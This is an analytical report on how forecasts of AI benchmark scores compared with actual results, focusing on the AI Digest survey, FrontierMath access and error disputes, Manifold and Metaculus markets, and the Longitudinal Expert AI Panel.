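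Epoch suspected that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 would have beaten Gemini 3 Pro if someone had tested them. If so, the true record was above 1.13, and the forecast was too low by more than the table shows. Google had no reason to look for the highest possible score, because it ran the test to check whether Gemini 3 Pro was approaching a level that would require stronger safeguards. It concluded that the model was still well below that level.

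The median forecast was bold compared with the human scores. METR had given skilled engineers eight hours on each task. The median engineer scored 0.66, and one at the 90th percentile scored 1.22. A year before the deadline, the best AI system roughly matched the median engineer, but only by making 128 half-hour attempts at each task and keeping the best. AI came close to the 90th-percentile score within a year, as the respondents had expected.

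Some people forecast much higher scores that were probably impossible. The survey materials estimated the highest score a person could reach on each task with a week of work. These estimates ranged from 1.25 to 2.53 and averaged 1.82, but some forecasts were above that average. Epoch's impression from the written explanations was that these people had not considered the limit. Those who forecast below 0.9 gave little reasoning, and one called their own answer a naive guess. The median can be accurate even when many forecasts are careless, as long as the careless ones fall on both sides of it.

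### Were respondents sure of the right things?

Respondents could add an 80% credible interval to each forecast, but on each benchmark question, fewer than 40% of those who answered gave a valid one.

| Benchmark | Valid intervals | Share containing the result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 149 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 146 | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 130 | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 127 | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 132 | 76.5% |

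About 81% of the 684 intervals contained the result, almost exactly what good calibration requires. On Cybench, the median forecast was 20 points too low, but 70% of intervals still contained the result because many forecasters had allowed for a much higher score than the one they thought most likely.

The pooled 81% is weak evidence of calibration, because all 684 intervals concern five results and scores on these tests tend to rise together. The people who gave intervals may also have been more careful than the rest. The OSWorld share is probably based on the earlier result of 66.3%, since Epoch published the figures before the correction. A result of 72.6% would be further from the median and may lie outside more of the intervals.

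Coverage also favors wide intervals. A respondent who gave a range of 30% to 90% for all four tests scored in percentages would have been right every time but told readers very little. A fuller assessment would account for the width of the intervals, but Epoch reported only how many contained the result.

### Did beliefs about human-level AI make a difference?

Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 or earlier tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. However, people can make the same forecast for SWE-bench and still disagree about when human-level AI will arrive. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, has argued that it is decades away. Epoch contrasted him with Eli Lifland, who at the time expected it around 2031, and attributed much of their disagreement to different views of how much benchmark scores reveal about progress towards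 human-level AI.

Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well on the benchmark questions as those who expected it later. The first group had an average forecasting score of −0.014 and the second had +0.059, where higher is better. This gap is tiny compared with the range of individual scores on the leaderboard, which ran from about −6 to 2. If the groups were equally good at forecasting, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 39% of the time (p = 0.39).

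The likely explanation is that the five tests did not consistently favour either group. High forecasts helped respondents' scores on Cybench and OSWorld but hurt them on SWE-bench Verified. Results for the staff of the AI Futures Project, who generally expected fast progress, fit this account. Three of them let the project publish their ranks: Jonas Vollmer came 10th, Thomas Larsen 16th and Kokotajlo 41st. Compared with other respondents, they did especially well on Cybench. Vollmer did worst on SWE-bench Verified, and Larsen and Kokotajlo did worst on RE-Bench, in each case because their forecasts were too high. Lifland was in charge of deciding the results and choosing the scoring method, and so stayed anonymous on the leaderboard.

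Cotra came third but overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, where the forecast came a week before o3. The crowd's median was far too low on two tests, but Cotra was, by Cotra's own description, somewhat too bullish about the same set of benchmarks. The survey therefore does not support a general rule that careful forecasters expect too little from AI.

The AI Futures Project suggested that AI was, naively, on track to reach human level in 2030, because that was the survey respondents' median date and they had been about right on benchmarks. But people who expected human-level AI after 2030 predicted the benchmarks just as well, so the same argument also supports a later date.

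## Which FrontierMath score counts, and who decides?

The AI Digest survey measured a year's progress on FrontierMath from a score that OpenAI reported to one that Epoch AI measured. Their scores for the same model can differ widely. For o3-mini, a smaller model released in early 2025, OpenAI reported 32% and Epoch measured 11%. Epoch's own results also depend on how runs are counted. In late 2025 the best single run had solved about 29% of the problems, but Epoch found that 57% had been solved by at least one model in at least one run. A question about "the best score" can therefore have several defensible answers, and whoever settles it has to choose one.

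### OpenAI's 25%

When OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, Mark Chen, its chief research officer, said the model could score over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning with a great deal of computing spent on each problem. OpenAI's chart also showed a lower score, about 8%. On Manifold, the trader Eric Neyman guessed that the lower score should be used, since the cost of the higher one was unknown. The survey's organisers settled on 24%. The same announcement thus supported answers from 8% to 25%, and Epoch had not yet run its own test of o3.

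### Who could see the problems?

In January 2025 a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, pointed out that Epoch had first publicly acknowledged OpenAI's support on the day OpenAI announced o3. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had followed strict confidentiality rules without knowing who was paying for the work. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied that the contract had barred Epoch from naming its funder until around the o3 launch, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder.

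Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* set out the terms of its contract with OpenAI. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see the statements and solutions of 250, and would receive only the statements of the other 50, the holdout set. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. The contract did not prevent Epoch from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was the sponsor, but Epoch admitted that it had not done so consistently.

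Access to a test can inflate a score in two ways. A company can train a model on the answers, or it can try many versions of a model on the problems and keep those that do best. Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the FrontierMath material. Commenters objected that this did not rule out the second method. OpenAI denied using any FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed OpenAI's score was genuine, but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested o3 on a holdout set of unseen problems, which Epoch was still writing.

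The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, considered even the finished set too weak. He argued that Epoch could not test o3 on problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen, because OpenAI would have the problem statements. The objection has some merit because a company could pay mathematicians to solve 50 problems, although that would require deliberate cheating.

Access is more restricted for Tier 4, the harder set that Epoch added in mid-2025. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI can see 28 of the 48 private problems, with their solutions, and Epoch keeps the other 20 to itself. In January 2026 Epoch AI reported that GPT-5.2 Pro had solved 5 of the 28 problems OpenAI could see and 10 of the 20 held-out problems. If access had helped much, the model should have done better on the problems OpenAI could see. However, the held-out problems may be easier,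 and the result concerns a model released a year after the disputed o3 score.

### The released o3

OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025. The model scored about 10% in Epoch's first test, and Epoch's highest figure for it is reportedly 18.7%. A TechCrunch article, reprinted by BusinessGhana, collected explanations for the difference from OpenAI's December demonstration. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used better supporting software, more computing power or a different selection of problems. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs another AI benchmark and had tested o3 before its release, said the public version was a different model, and that every released version was smaller than the one it had tested. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had optimised the public model for speed and everyday use, so its scores might differ from those in the demonstration.

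The selection of problems can explain only part of the gap. OpenAI had used an early set of 180 problems, and Epoch used a later set of 290. As Epoch AI noted in a comparison with human teams, the mix of Tiers 1, 2 and 3 had changed from 25%, 50% and 25% to 20%, 40% and 40%, so the later set had more of the hardest problems. If a model solves shares *a*, *b* and *c* of the three tiers, its scores on the two sets are

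early set: 0.25*a* + 0.50*b* + 0.25*c*

later set: 0.20*a* + 0.40*b* + 0.40*c*

The later score equals 0.8 times the early score plus 0.2*c*, where *c* is the score on Tier 3. A model that scored 25% on the early set would score at least 20% on the later one, even if it solved nothing in Tier 3. This assumes that problems within each tier were about equally hard in both sets, and it ignores luck, which moves a score on 180 problems by roughly three points either way.

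The change in mix could account for about 5 of the 15 points between OpenAI's 25% and Epoch's 10%. It could account for most of the gap to 18.7%, but only if o3 had solved almost nothing in Tier 3. The rest probably came from the model version, the software and the computing budget. OpenAI's lower December score of about 8% was close to Epoch's first result, which fits that explanation. The 25% was probably a real score from a system that OpenAI never sold.

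### Harder problems, then corrected ones

After Tier 4 was added, "FrontierMath" could mean either 300 problems or 350. Neyman had asked the survey's organisers about this in advance, and they had answered that only the original benchmark would count. At the end of 2025, the records were about 118 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 9 of the 48 in Tier 4. A system that matched both records would score 40.7% on the original set and 37.6% on the two sets combined. The creator of Manifold's *Will an AI achieve >80% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2027?* had also limited the market to the original benchmark, but still had to confirm in February 2026 that this excluded Tier 4.

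In January 2026, after testing GPT-5.2 Pro, Epoch AI corrected two Tier 4 problems. The grading program for one was faulty, so Epoch regraded the stored answers and gave credit to five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. The other problem was misstated, so Epoch reran it on every model that had scored over 10% on Tier 4, and two of them solved the corrected version. Tier 4 has 48 problems, each worth about two percentage points, so the two corrections could raise a model's score by about four points without any change in its ability.

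A larger revision followed. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, Epoch had corrected 123 problems and removed 5 in Tiers 1 to 3, and corrected 12 and removed 7 in Tier 4. In total, it corrected or removed 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42%.

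Epoch moved results on the old edition to a separate page because scores on the two editions are not comparable. The old scores were probably too low, since a system could solve a problem correctly and still fail to match a faulty answer. If no system could earn credit on any faulty problem, the highest possible score on the old Tiers 1 to 3 would have been about 57%, and a system scoring 40.7% would have solved about 71% of the sound problems. The true effect was presumably smaller, since some corrections may have been to problems that systems could already solve.

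These faults also undermined some forecasters' reasoning. In 2024 a trader on Manifold's *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2027?* assumed that about 5% of problems had errors, and concluded that a system would need to solve around 90% of the rest. In fact 42% of the problems had errors, so a score of 85% may have been impossible on the old edition. Epoch estimated in late 2025 that even with repeated runs, the models it had tested would level off below 70%. That limit probably reflected faulty problems as well as the models' weaknesses.

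### Should a company's own score count?

Question writers have taken opposite approaches to which scores count. Manifold's *Will an AI achieve >30% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* accepted any credible report, including a blog post, and resolved to "yes" on 31 January 2025, when a trader pointed to OpenAI's 32% for o3-mini. On Epoch's measurements, no system had yet passed 30% in the autumn. The answer would have been "yes" by the end of the year either way, but with a summer deadline it would have depended on whose scores counted.

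For Manifold's *What will be o3's score on FrontierMath?*, the creator chose the highest score that OpenAI claimed after releasing the model, and excluded the December figure and Epoch's holdout set. Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4* relied on Epoch's results page and accepted only single attempts.

The longest argument took place under Manifold's copy of the AI Digest question. The trader bens wanted to exclude company scores, arguing that companies have strong incentives to choose favorable conditions and that OpenAI's 32% for o3-mini was more than double Epoch's figure. Bens compared this to a student taking an exam with unlimited time and internet access, whose result could not fairly be compared with anyone else's. The trader Bayesian replied that a different setup is not fraud, because a system can work through a problem many times, compare its attempts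 and choose one answer without seeing the solution. Bayesian also argued that traders were betting on the best AI system, and that Epoch's simpler setup could understate its abilities.

The survey's rules favored Bayesian in principle. They allowed supporting software, and Eli Lifland had said that taking a majority vote among a system's answers was probably acceptable within the cost limit. But nobody could check the cost of OpenAI's runs, so Binksmith and colleagues still listed o3's 24% as unconfirmed in May 2025. The choice of source hardly mattered at the end of the year, because Epoch's 40.7% and OpenAI's 40.3% fell in the same bin on Manifold.

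Independent testing also involves judgement calls. When Epoch tested Gemini 3 Pro, 10 of the 290 problems failed for technical reasons even after repeated tries, and Epoch marked them as wrong. The model scored 38%. Leaving those problems out would give about 39%, which could change the result of a bet if the line between two bins fell between those scores.

### What a rule has to settle in advance

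A question writer has to name the tester and use the same one for the starting score and the result. The survey's apparent gain of 17 points mixes a year of progress with a change of tester. Separate questions about company claims and Epoch's runs would avoid this. A single question that allows either source mostly rewards forecasters for guessing which figure the organisers will accept.

The rule also needs to cover which version of the test counts and what happens if it is revised. Under Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, which follows AI Digest's survey for 2026, an updated edition replaces the old one if it is of "comparable difficulty". Someone has to judge whether an edition with 19 of 50 problems corrected or removed meets that standard. Polymarket's *OpenAI GPT score on FrontierMath Benchmark by June 30?* relied on Epoch's leaderboard for Tiers 1 to 3, and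 Epoch replaced the problems 18 days before the deadline. Anyone who had bet on slow progress could then lose because of the revision alone.

Metaculus instead annulled the Tier 4 part of its question *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks*, probably because of the June revision, and resolved the parts on other tests. The question had a deadline of September 2026, and 143 people had forecast on it. Annulment is fair to forecasters who could not have foreseen the change, but it discards their forecasts. Keeping the old edition preserves the original question, provided that somebody still tests new models on it. A rule could combine the two by using the old edition while Epoch reports scores on it and annulling the question if Epoch stops.

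Limits on attempts and cost must be workable even when a company publishes little. AI Digest's 2026 method starts by estimating what people would charge to solve each problem. Suppose a system solves five problems out of ten, and the five cheapest for people to solve would cost $200, $300, $400, $600 and $1,000, a total of $2,500. The organisers add the largest amount, $1,000, for each of the five unsolved problems, which gives a limit of $7,500. This puts people and machines under comparable budgets, but the organisers still have to guess the human costs and often the machine's. A rule should therefore specify what happens to a score whose cost is unknown.

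A published score can change within hours. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) tracked changes to OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of GPT-6 Astra. The announcement first gave Anthropic's Fable 5.1 a score of 87.8% on the corrected Tier 4, then 78% three hours later, and 83% the next day. On 41 private problems, those scores correspond to 36, 32 and 34 correct answers. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few points and that it had made fixes to give its best estimates. Astra's own score stayed at 97.6%, so the changes would not have affected a question about the best score, but a question about Anthropic's score would have had three answers in two days. Besides a deadline, a question should state when the score will be read and the date after which corrections no longer count. AI Digest's 2026 rules let the judge decide whether to count a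 model released before the deadline but tested after it.

Some cases will still require judgement, so the question should name the person who decides them. AI Digest names Lifland, and Manifold's staff agreed to follow AI Digest's decisions on Manifold's copies of the questions. Other markets leave the decision to their creator. In November 2025 the creator of Manifold's *What will be true of the SOTA AI on the FrontierMath benchmark* had still not decided whether to use Epoch's figures or the highest reported score, and planned to ask somebody uninvolved if the top model differed between the two. The creator of the market on o3's score promised to use personal judgement if OpenAI published nothing within two weeks of release, but also said they intended to trade in the market. A judge who has bet on the answer should let someone else decide.

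## How did forecasts of FrontierMath scores turn out?

Between late 2024 and spring 2026, forecasters made more than a dozen dated predictions of FrontierMath scores. Most missed by ten points or more, some too low and some too high. These are the results against which to judge them:

| Date | Problems | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Tiers 1 to 3 | 2% |
| December 2024 | Tiers 1 to 3 | about 25% (OpenAI's figure) |
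| July 2025 | Tier 4 | about 5% |
| December 2025 | Tiers 1 to 3 | 40.7% |
| January 2026 | Tier 4 | 31% |
| September 2026 | Tiers 1 to 3, revised | 94% |
| September 2026 | Tier 4, revised | 97.6% |

The 94% comes from *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), in which the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. The Next Web (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. Both scores are on the corrected June 2026 edition of the test, so the rise from 40.7% to 94% reflects repairs to the test as well as better AI systems.

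### Before and after o3

The AI Digest survey was open when OpenAI announced o3, so it recorded forecasts from before and after the announcement. Epoch AI wrote that the median forecast for the end of 2025 was "around 30% below" the actual result of 40.7% before the announcement, and "around 10% too high" after it. These figures could mean percentages or percentage points, so the earlier median would have been about 28% or about 11%.

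Only the second reading fits Binksmith and colleagues' observation that o3's score of 24% was already above the median forecast of people who answered before the announcement. That median must therefore have been about 11%, not 28%. If Epoch used points in both halves of the sentence, the median after the announcement was about 51%.

The people who forecast 11% expected the best score to rise more than fivefold in 13 months, but within three weeks OpenAI reported a score more than twice their forecast. They had good reason to think the test was hard. The survey materials quoted the mathematician Terence Tao, who thought that the only way to solve such problems in the near term, without a true specialist, was for something like a graduate student to work with AI and algebra software.

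Their forecast was 1.71 too low in log odds, a larger error than the survey's on Cybench (1.03) and close to the 2021 forecasters' on MATH (1.94). The best systems had started with single-digit scores on both MATH and FrontierMath. The survey's overall median of 40% hid this similarity because it included the later, higher forecasts. If the organisers had closed the survey on 19 December, FrontierMath would have been its worst forecast instead of its best.

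The later respondents overestimated the score by about 10 points, or 0.42 in log odds. Part of the reason may be that they started from OpenAI's score for o3, while the result came from Epoch's tests. They expected a gain of about 27 points, from 24% to 51%. Adding 27 points to Epoch's highest score for o3, 18.7%, gives about 46%, which is only 5 points too high. But OpenAI's figure at the end of 2025 was 40.3%, almost the same as Epoch's. Using only OpenAI's scores, the gain was about 16 points, 11 fewer than the respondents expected.

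### Other forecasts for the end of 2025

Most of the forecasts that people made after o3 were also too high, some by much more than the survey's:

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Forecast | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest, before o3 | December 2024 | about 11% | about 30 too low |
| AI Digest, after o3 | December 2024 to January 2025 | about 51% | about 10 too high |
| Metaculus, 15 people | early 2025 | 65.7% | 25 too high |
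| Manifold, cash version | February 2025 | about 56% | about 15 too high |
| Epoch's analyst | May 2025 | over 50% | at least 9 too high |
| Manifold, separate market | July 2025 | 55.1% | 14 too high |
| Manifold, main market | October 2025 | below 35% | at least 6 too low |
| Metaculus, 22 people | last estimate | 42.4% | 1.7 too high |

Metaculus had the least accurate crowd forecast of early 2025, although only 15 people had contributed to it. Metaculus's last estimate was very close, but that is weak evidence of skill because forecasters could update their predictions as new scores came out.

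The figure for Manifold's cash version is an estimate from the prices of its score ranges. When that market closed on 12 February, the prices implied a 59% chance of a score of 50% or more. If the probability was spread evenly within each range, the median was about 56%. In July 2025, the average forecast on Manifold's *Top FrontierMath score in 2025?* was 55.1%, and traders gave a 56% chance to the range from 40% to 74%, which contained the actual score.

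By late October the traders had overcorrected and expected too low a score. In Manifold's main market they put 57% on a score below 35%, and only 9% on the range from 40% to 45% that contained the result. An equal split among the six ranges would have put about 17% on the correct one. Epoch's best single run at that point had solved about 29% of the problems, and traders disagreed about how much better a system could do. One argued that a single model might reach 70% without retries, although Epoch considered that the limit for all the models combined. Another objected that the models' combined attempts had so far solved only 57%. Within two months, scores from Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 had ruled out a result below 35%.

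### Why were forecasts for 2025 too high?

The Epoch analyst who reviewed the survey had also forecast too high a score. In May 2025 the analyst expected the best score to be clearly above 50% by the end of the year, and thought even 75% would have been a reasonable forecast. The analyst explained that about 25% of the problems were at undergraduate level, 50% at graduate level and 25% at research level, so a system that could do most of the graduate-level problems might score close to 75%. Simulations of progress, based on the little data available, also pointed to high scores.

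The analyst identified two mistakes. The first was expecting AI to progress through the tiers in order. The tiers describe how hard a problem is for people, but a model can sometimes guess the answer to a hard problem with an informal argument, without the mathematics needed for a proof. The second was reading too much into o3's sudden jump.

The 75% estimate had a third problem. By the time Epoch scored the 2025 models, the hardest tier made up 40% of the benchmark, so a system that solved all of the two easier tiers and none of the hardest would have scored 60%.

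Errors in the test may explain more of the overestimate. When Epoch AI released the test, it estimated that 7% of the problems had errors, according to its *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models*. The true share was about six times that, which forecasters had no reason to guess. If no system could earn credit for a faulty problem, the highest possible score on the old edition was about 57%, below the median Metaculus forecast of 65.7%.

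The limit of 57% happens to match the share of problems that AI models had collectively solved at least once by October 2025. The models probably hadn't solved every sound problem, because some of the problems they solved were presumably faulty. Still, the match suggests that the forecasts made after o3 were too high as predictions of the score, but may have been about right, or even too low, as predictions of what AI could do.

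The analyst's broader expectation held up better. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* compared AI with teams of people on a small sample of the problems. The average team solved 19%, OpenAI's o4-mini solved 22%, and all the teams together solved 35%. The post estimated that the most informative human benchmark for the whole test was between 30% and 50%, and predicted that AI would soon be clearly better than people. The 40.7% score at the end of 2025 is near the middle of that range, and the 2026 scores are far above it.

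### Forecasts for 2026 and 2030

Forecasts for years after 2025 were much too low. In the summer of 2025, the median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* predicted a score of 75% on Tiers 1 to 3 by 2030, while the median member of the public predicted 50%. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant (p < 0.001). Across all the panel's questions, superforecasters expected slightly less progress than the experts.

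AI passed both medians by September 2026, more than three years early. About 23% of the experts expected AI to saturate the test by 2030, which the panel's organisers defined as scoring at least 90%. (Because many people choose round numbers, the organisers averaged the share who forecast at least 90% and the share who forecast more than 90%.) The other 77% gave a median forecast for 2030 below the score AI had reached by September 2026.

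Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and forecast 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030. AI came within three points of the 2030 forecast in 2026. The 2026 forecast was therefore at least 62 points too low, or 3.5 in log odds, a bigger miss than the one on MATH. Repairs to the test cannot explain the miss, because the record on the unrevised problems was already 40.7% a year before the deadline. OpenAI had reported 32% for o3-mini in January 2025, so Todd's forecast only makes sense as a prediction of scores in Epoch's own tests, where the best single run was about 29% that autumn. Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel, so the typical member expected an even lower score.

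Todd gave two reasons for the miss. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so Todd's forecasts often fell between the faster and slower trends. Todd had also thought about gains in percentage points instead of proportions. If scores grow steadily on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is equivalent to one from 10% to 20%, not 10% to 12%. This pattern can't continue at higher scores, since a score of 60% cannot double. Todd also described the forecasts as rushed, and reported doing better after correcting both mistakes at the end of 2025.

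Manifold's traders came closer than the expert panel. In July 2025, traders in its market *By when will AI score >= 80% on FrontierMath* gave a 16% chance to 2025, 41% to 2026 and 26% to 2027. AI reached 80% in 2026, the year they had considered most likely. Their prices implied a 57% chance that this would happen by the end of 2026. The median expert on the panel, asked the same summer, did not expect 80% even by 2030. The market had only 41 traders and used play money, so a few enthusiasts could have moved the price.

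By late October, traders in a similar Manifold market gave a score above 80% before 2027 a 41% chance. In June 2026, traders in Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* gave a score of at least 80% a 99% chance.

### Tier 4

When Epoch launched Tier 4 on 11 July 2025, the best score was about 5%, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), an article for the Chinese outlet QbitAI. Across all attempts, the models had solved only three problems, and their solutions relied on correct assumptions that they had not justified. The article also recalls a warning from Epoch's page of sample problems that AI might not solve some of them for decades.

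Tier 4 took 14 months to saturate. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. Jay Pantone, the Marquette University mathematician who wrote the problem, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was close to his own.

Traders on Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score by Dec 31* started with much more information than Epoch had in 2025. The record was already 31% in January 2026. Their prices implied a median of about 64% in February and about 68% in May. Between those dates GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38%, and one trader said they had probably overreacted to the news. In both months traders gave a score of 90% or more only a 4% chance. The best score four months later was 97.6%, about 30 points above the May median.

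As with the forecasts for 2025, the size of that miss depends on the faulty problems, though here the repairs made the forecasts look worse. If no system could have earned credit for the 19 of 50 problems that Epoch later corrected or removed, the highest possible score on Tier 4 before the repairs was 62%, and the traders' median was slightly too high for that version of the test. The market's rules allowed for a revised edition, so traders could have bet on a repair as well as on better models, but few seem to have done so. Manifold traders gave a Tier 4 score of at least 80% a 16% chance in May and a 98.9% chance by June. Metaculus annulled its Tier 4 question, so nobody can score those forecasts.

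Forecasters did better on FrontierMath Open Problems, a related list of problems that mathematicians had not solved. Metaculus asked how many of them AI would have solved by 1 May 2026. The crowd gave about 63% to one or none, which was the result, 29.3% to exactly two, and 8.1% to more than two. The crowd was right to expect slow progress by that deadline, but AI research in mathematics sped up sharply afterwards, and Todd wrote that by October AI had solved hundreds of open problems. On another new set, in which a system must write complete, computer-checkable proofs of open Erdős problems, GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of 68 in September. Anyone forecasting that score now has to start near zero, as the AI Digest respondents did in November 2024.

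### Following the latest news

Forecasts of FrontierMath scores were too low before o3, too high for 2025 after it, and far too low for 2026. Forecasters who assumed that the most recent pace would continue would produce this pattern. After o3 raised the record by more than 20 points in a few weeks, they expected more large jumps. In the autumn of 2025, when Epoch's best single run was still under 30%, Manifold's traders expected the year to end below 35% and became less confident that AI would reach 80% in 2026. Todd's forecast for 2026 also dates from those slower months.

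The faulty problems may also explain part of this pattern. They held scores down in 2025, and repairing them raised scores in 2026, so a forecaster with a steady and accurate view of AI's abilities would have looked too optimistic one year and too pessimistic the next. This cannot explain the forecasts made before o3, or those that scores on the unrevised test had already passed by December 2025, but it could explain many of the overestimates in between.

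## What did the expert panel begun in 2025 expect, and what happened?

The expert forecast of FrontierMath scores in 2030 came from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and judge forecasts, runs the panel and plans to survey its members about once a month for at least three years. Later surveys covered LiveCodeBench Pro and METR's time horizon. AI matched the experts' 2030 forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro within weeks. It came close to their end-of-2026 forecast for the time horizon before the survey closed.

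### Who is on the panel

The institute wanted the experts policymakers would be most likely to consult about AI. It listed highly cited computer scientists and economists, contributors to the largest AI models, research staff at policy institutes, and people on *Time* magazine's lists of influential figures in AI. Invited experts could also recommend colleagues. The institute's lists held about 4,000 names, and 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public, most of whom had worked hard in the institute's earlier studies.

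Experts who accept an invitation to join a panel may think differently from those who decline. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 28% of the experts who responded had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI, compared with 14% of those invited. Only 8% worked at a leading AI lab, compared with 18% of those invited. The institute therefore weighted the responses so that the respondents resembled the invitation list in age, experience, employer and several other traits. The main results hardly changed. Weighting can't correct for traits that the institute didn't record, but there is no sign here that a skewed sample produced the low forecasts.

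Experts earn $2,000 for a full year, or about $167 per survey. Superforecasters earn about $83 per survey, and members of the public earn $8. The institute also gives prizes for accuracy and for the best written explanations, which human and AI judges score by unpublished criteria.

The median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey of five or six questions and the median superforecaster spent 90, or roughly 8 and 16 minutes per question. The timer stopped when someone left the page, so these figures leave out some of the research. Even so, the experts' forecasts are closer to considered first impressions than to forecasts made after an afternoon's work on a single question.

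Surveying the same experts repeatedly lets the institute tell whether a change in the median forecast comes from people changing their minds or from different people responding. The institute can also identify the members whose short-range forecasts were most accurate and see what they expect for 2030 or 2040. Both uses depend on experts continuing to respond. The number who completed the survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves, then by only 4% between the second and third.

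### LiveCodeBench Pro

In the fourth wave, which ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025, panelists forecast the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test based on programming contests. *LiveCodeBench Pro*, the 2025 paper that introduced the test, reported that no model solved any of the hard problems on the first attempt without outside tools, while the best model solved 53% of the medium ones. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030.

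GPT-5.2 reached 33%, and the institute learned of the score after the survey closed. The model came out on 11 December, so panelists who answered in the last nine days could have known about it, though probably not about this result. The test's problems change over time, but the question counts the highest score on any set of them, so the answer for 2026 cannot be lower than 33%. The median expert's forecast for 2026 was at least 19 points too low, or 1.1 in log odds, which is slightly larger than the AI Digest survey's error on Cybench. AI matched the 2030 forecast about five years early.

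An anonymous commenter on the institute's post objected that this overstates the progress. GPT-5.2's score came from a set of only 15 problems, so each problem was worth almost seven points. When the institute asked the question, the four best models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five, adding two to the total.

| Problems solved out of 15 | Score | What it corresponds to |
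|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7% | Each of the four best models at the time of the survey |
| 2 | 13.3% | Median expert forecast for 2026 (14%) |
| 3 | 20% | All earlier models combined |
| 5 | 33.3% | GPT-5.2, and the median expert forecast for 2030 |
| 8 | 53.3% | Todd's figure for the end of 2025 (53%) |
| 9 | 60% | Lowest 2030 forecast among the top quarter of superforecasters |

The comment makes a fair point about the size of the advance, since on a set this small a rise from 7% to 33% means four more problems, and results from other models had already shown that some of them were within reach. But the panel had to forecast the best score of a single model. The median expert expected that score to rise by one problem by the end of 2026, but GPT-5.2 had already solved four more.

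Luck could also explain part of the jump. If the 15 problems are equally hard and a model has a 20% chance of solving each one, it will solve five or more about 16% of the time. With a 14% chance per problem, it will do so about 5% of the time. The record is the best result from several models, so the chance that at least one of them gets lucky is higher than these figures. A forecaster might have judged the models' ability correctly and still missed the record, although a careful one would have allowed for this.

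Todd says the best score had reached 53% by the end of 2025, but names neither the system nor the source. The 33% and 53% scores could come from the same set of 15 problems, as five and eight correct answers, with the higher score belonging to another system or a later test of GPT-5.2. The 53% in the original paper is a separate figure, for an earlier model on medium problems. If Todd is right, luck becomes a poor explanation, because a model with a 20% chance on each of 15 problems would solve eight or more less than 1% of the time.

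Measured against the 53% figure, the median expert's forecast for 2026 would be at least 39 points too low, or 1.9 in log odds, about as large an error as in the 2021 forecast for MATH. Todd forecast 23% for the end of 2026, well above the average for every group on the panel, but that was too low by either figure. Panelists disagreed a great deal. A quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030, and even those forecasts may prove too low.

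### METR's time horizon

In the eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists to forecast the longest time horizon AI would reach by the end of the year, using the stricter version that requires 80% success. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

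On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. That was above the public's median and about 20 minutes below the other two medians, with more than seven months of the year left. Todd dates the three-hour mark to April, presumably counting from the model's release rather than METR's measurement.

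Recent growth had pointed to a higher number than the panel's medians did. The record was 25 minutes in August 2025, when METR tested GPT-5 (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). By the time the survey opened, about eight and a half months later, it had grown 3.6-fold. The same growth over another eight and a half months would have brought it to 5.4 hours by the end of 2026, whereas the panel's medians implied that it would only slightly more than double. The growth rate is approximate because METR had enlarged its set of tasks in between. Todd forecast 6 hours, with a range of about 5 to 9.

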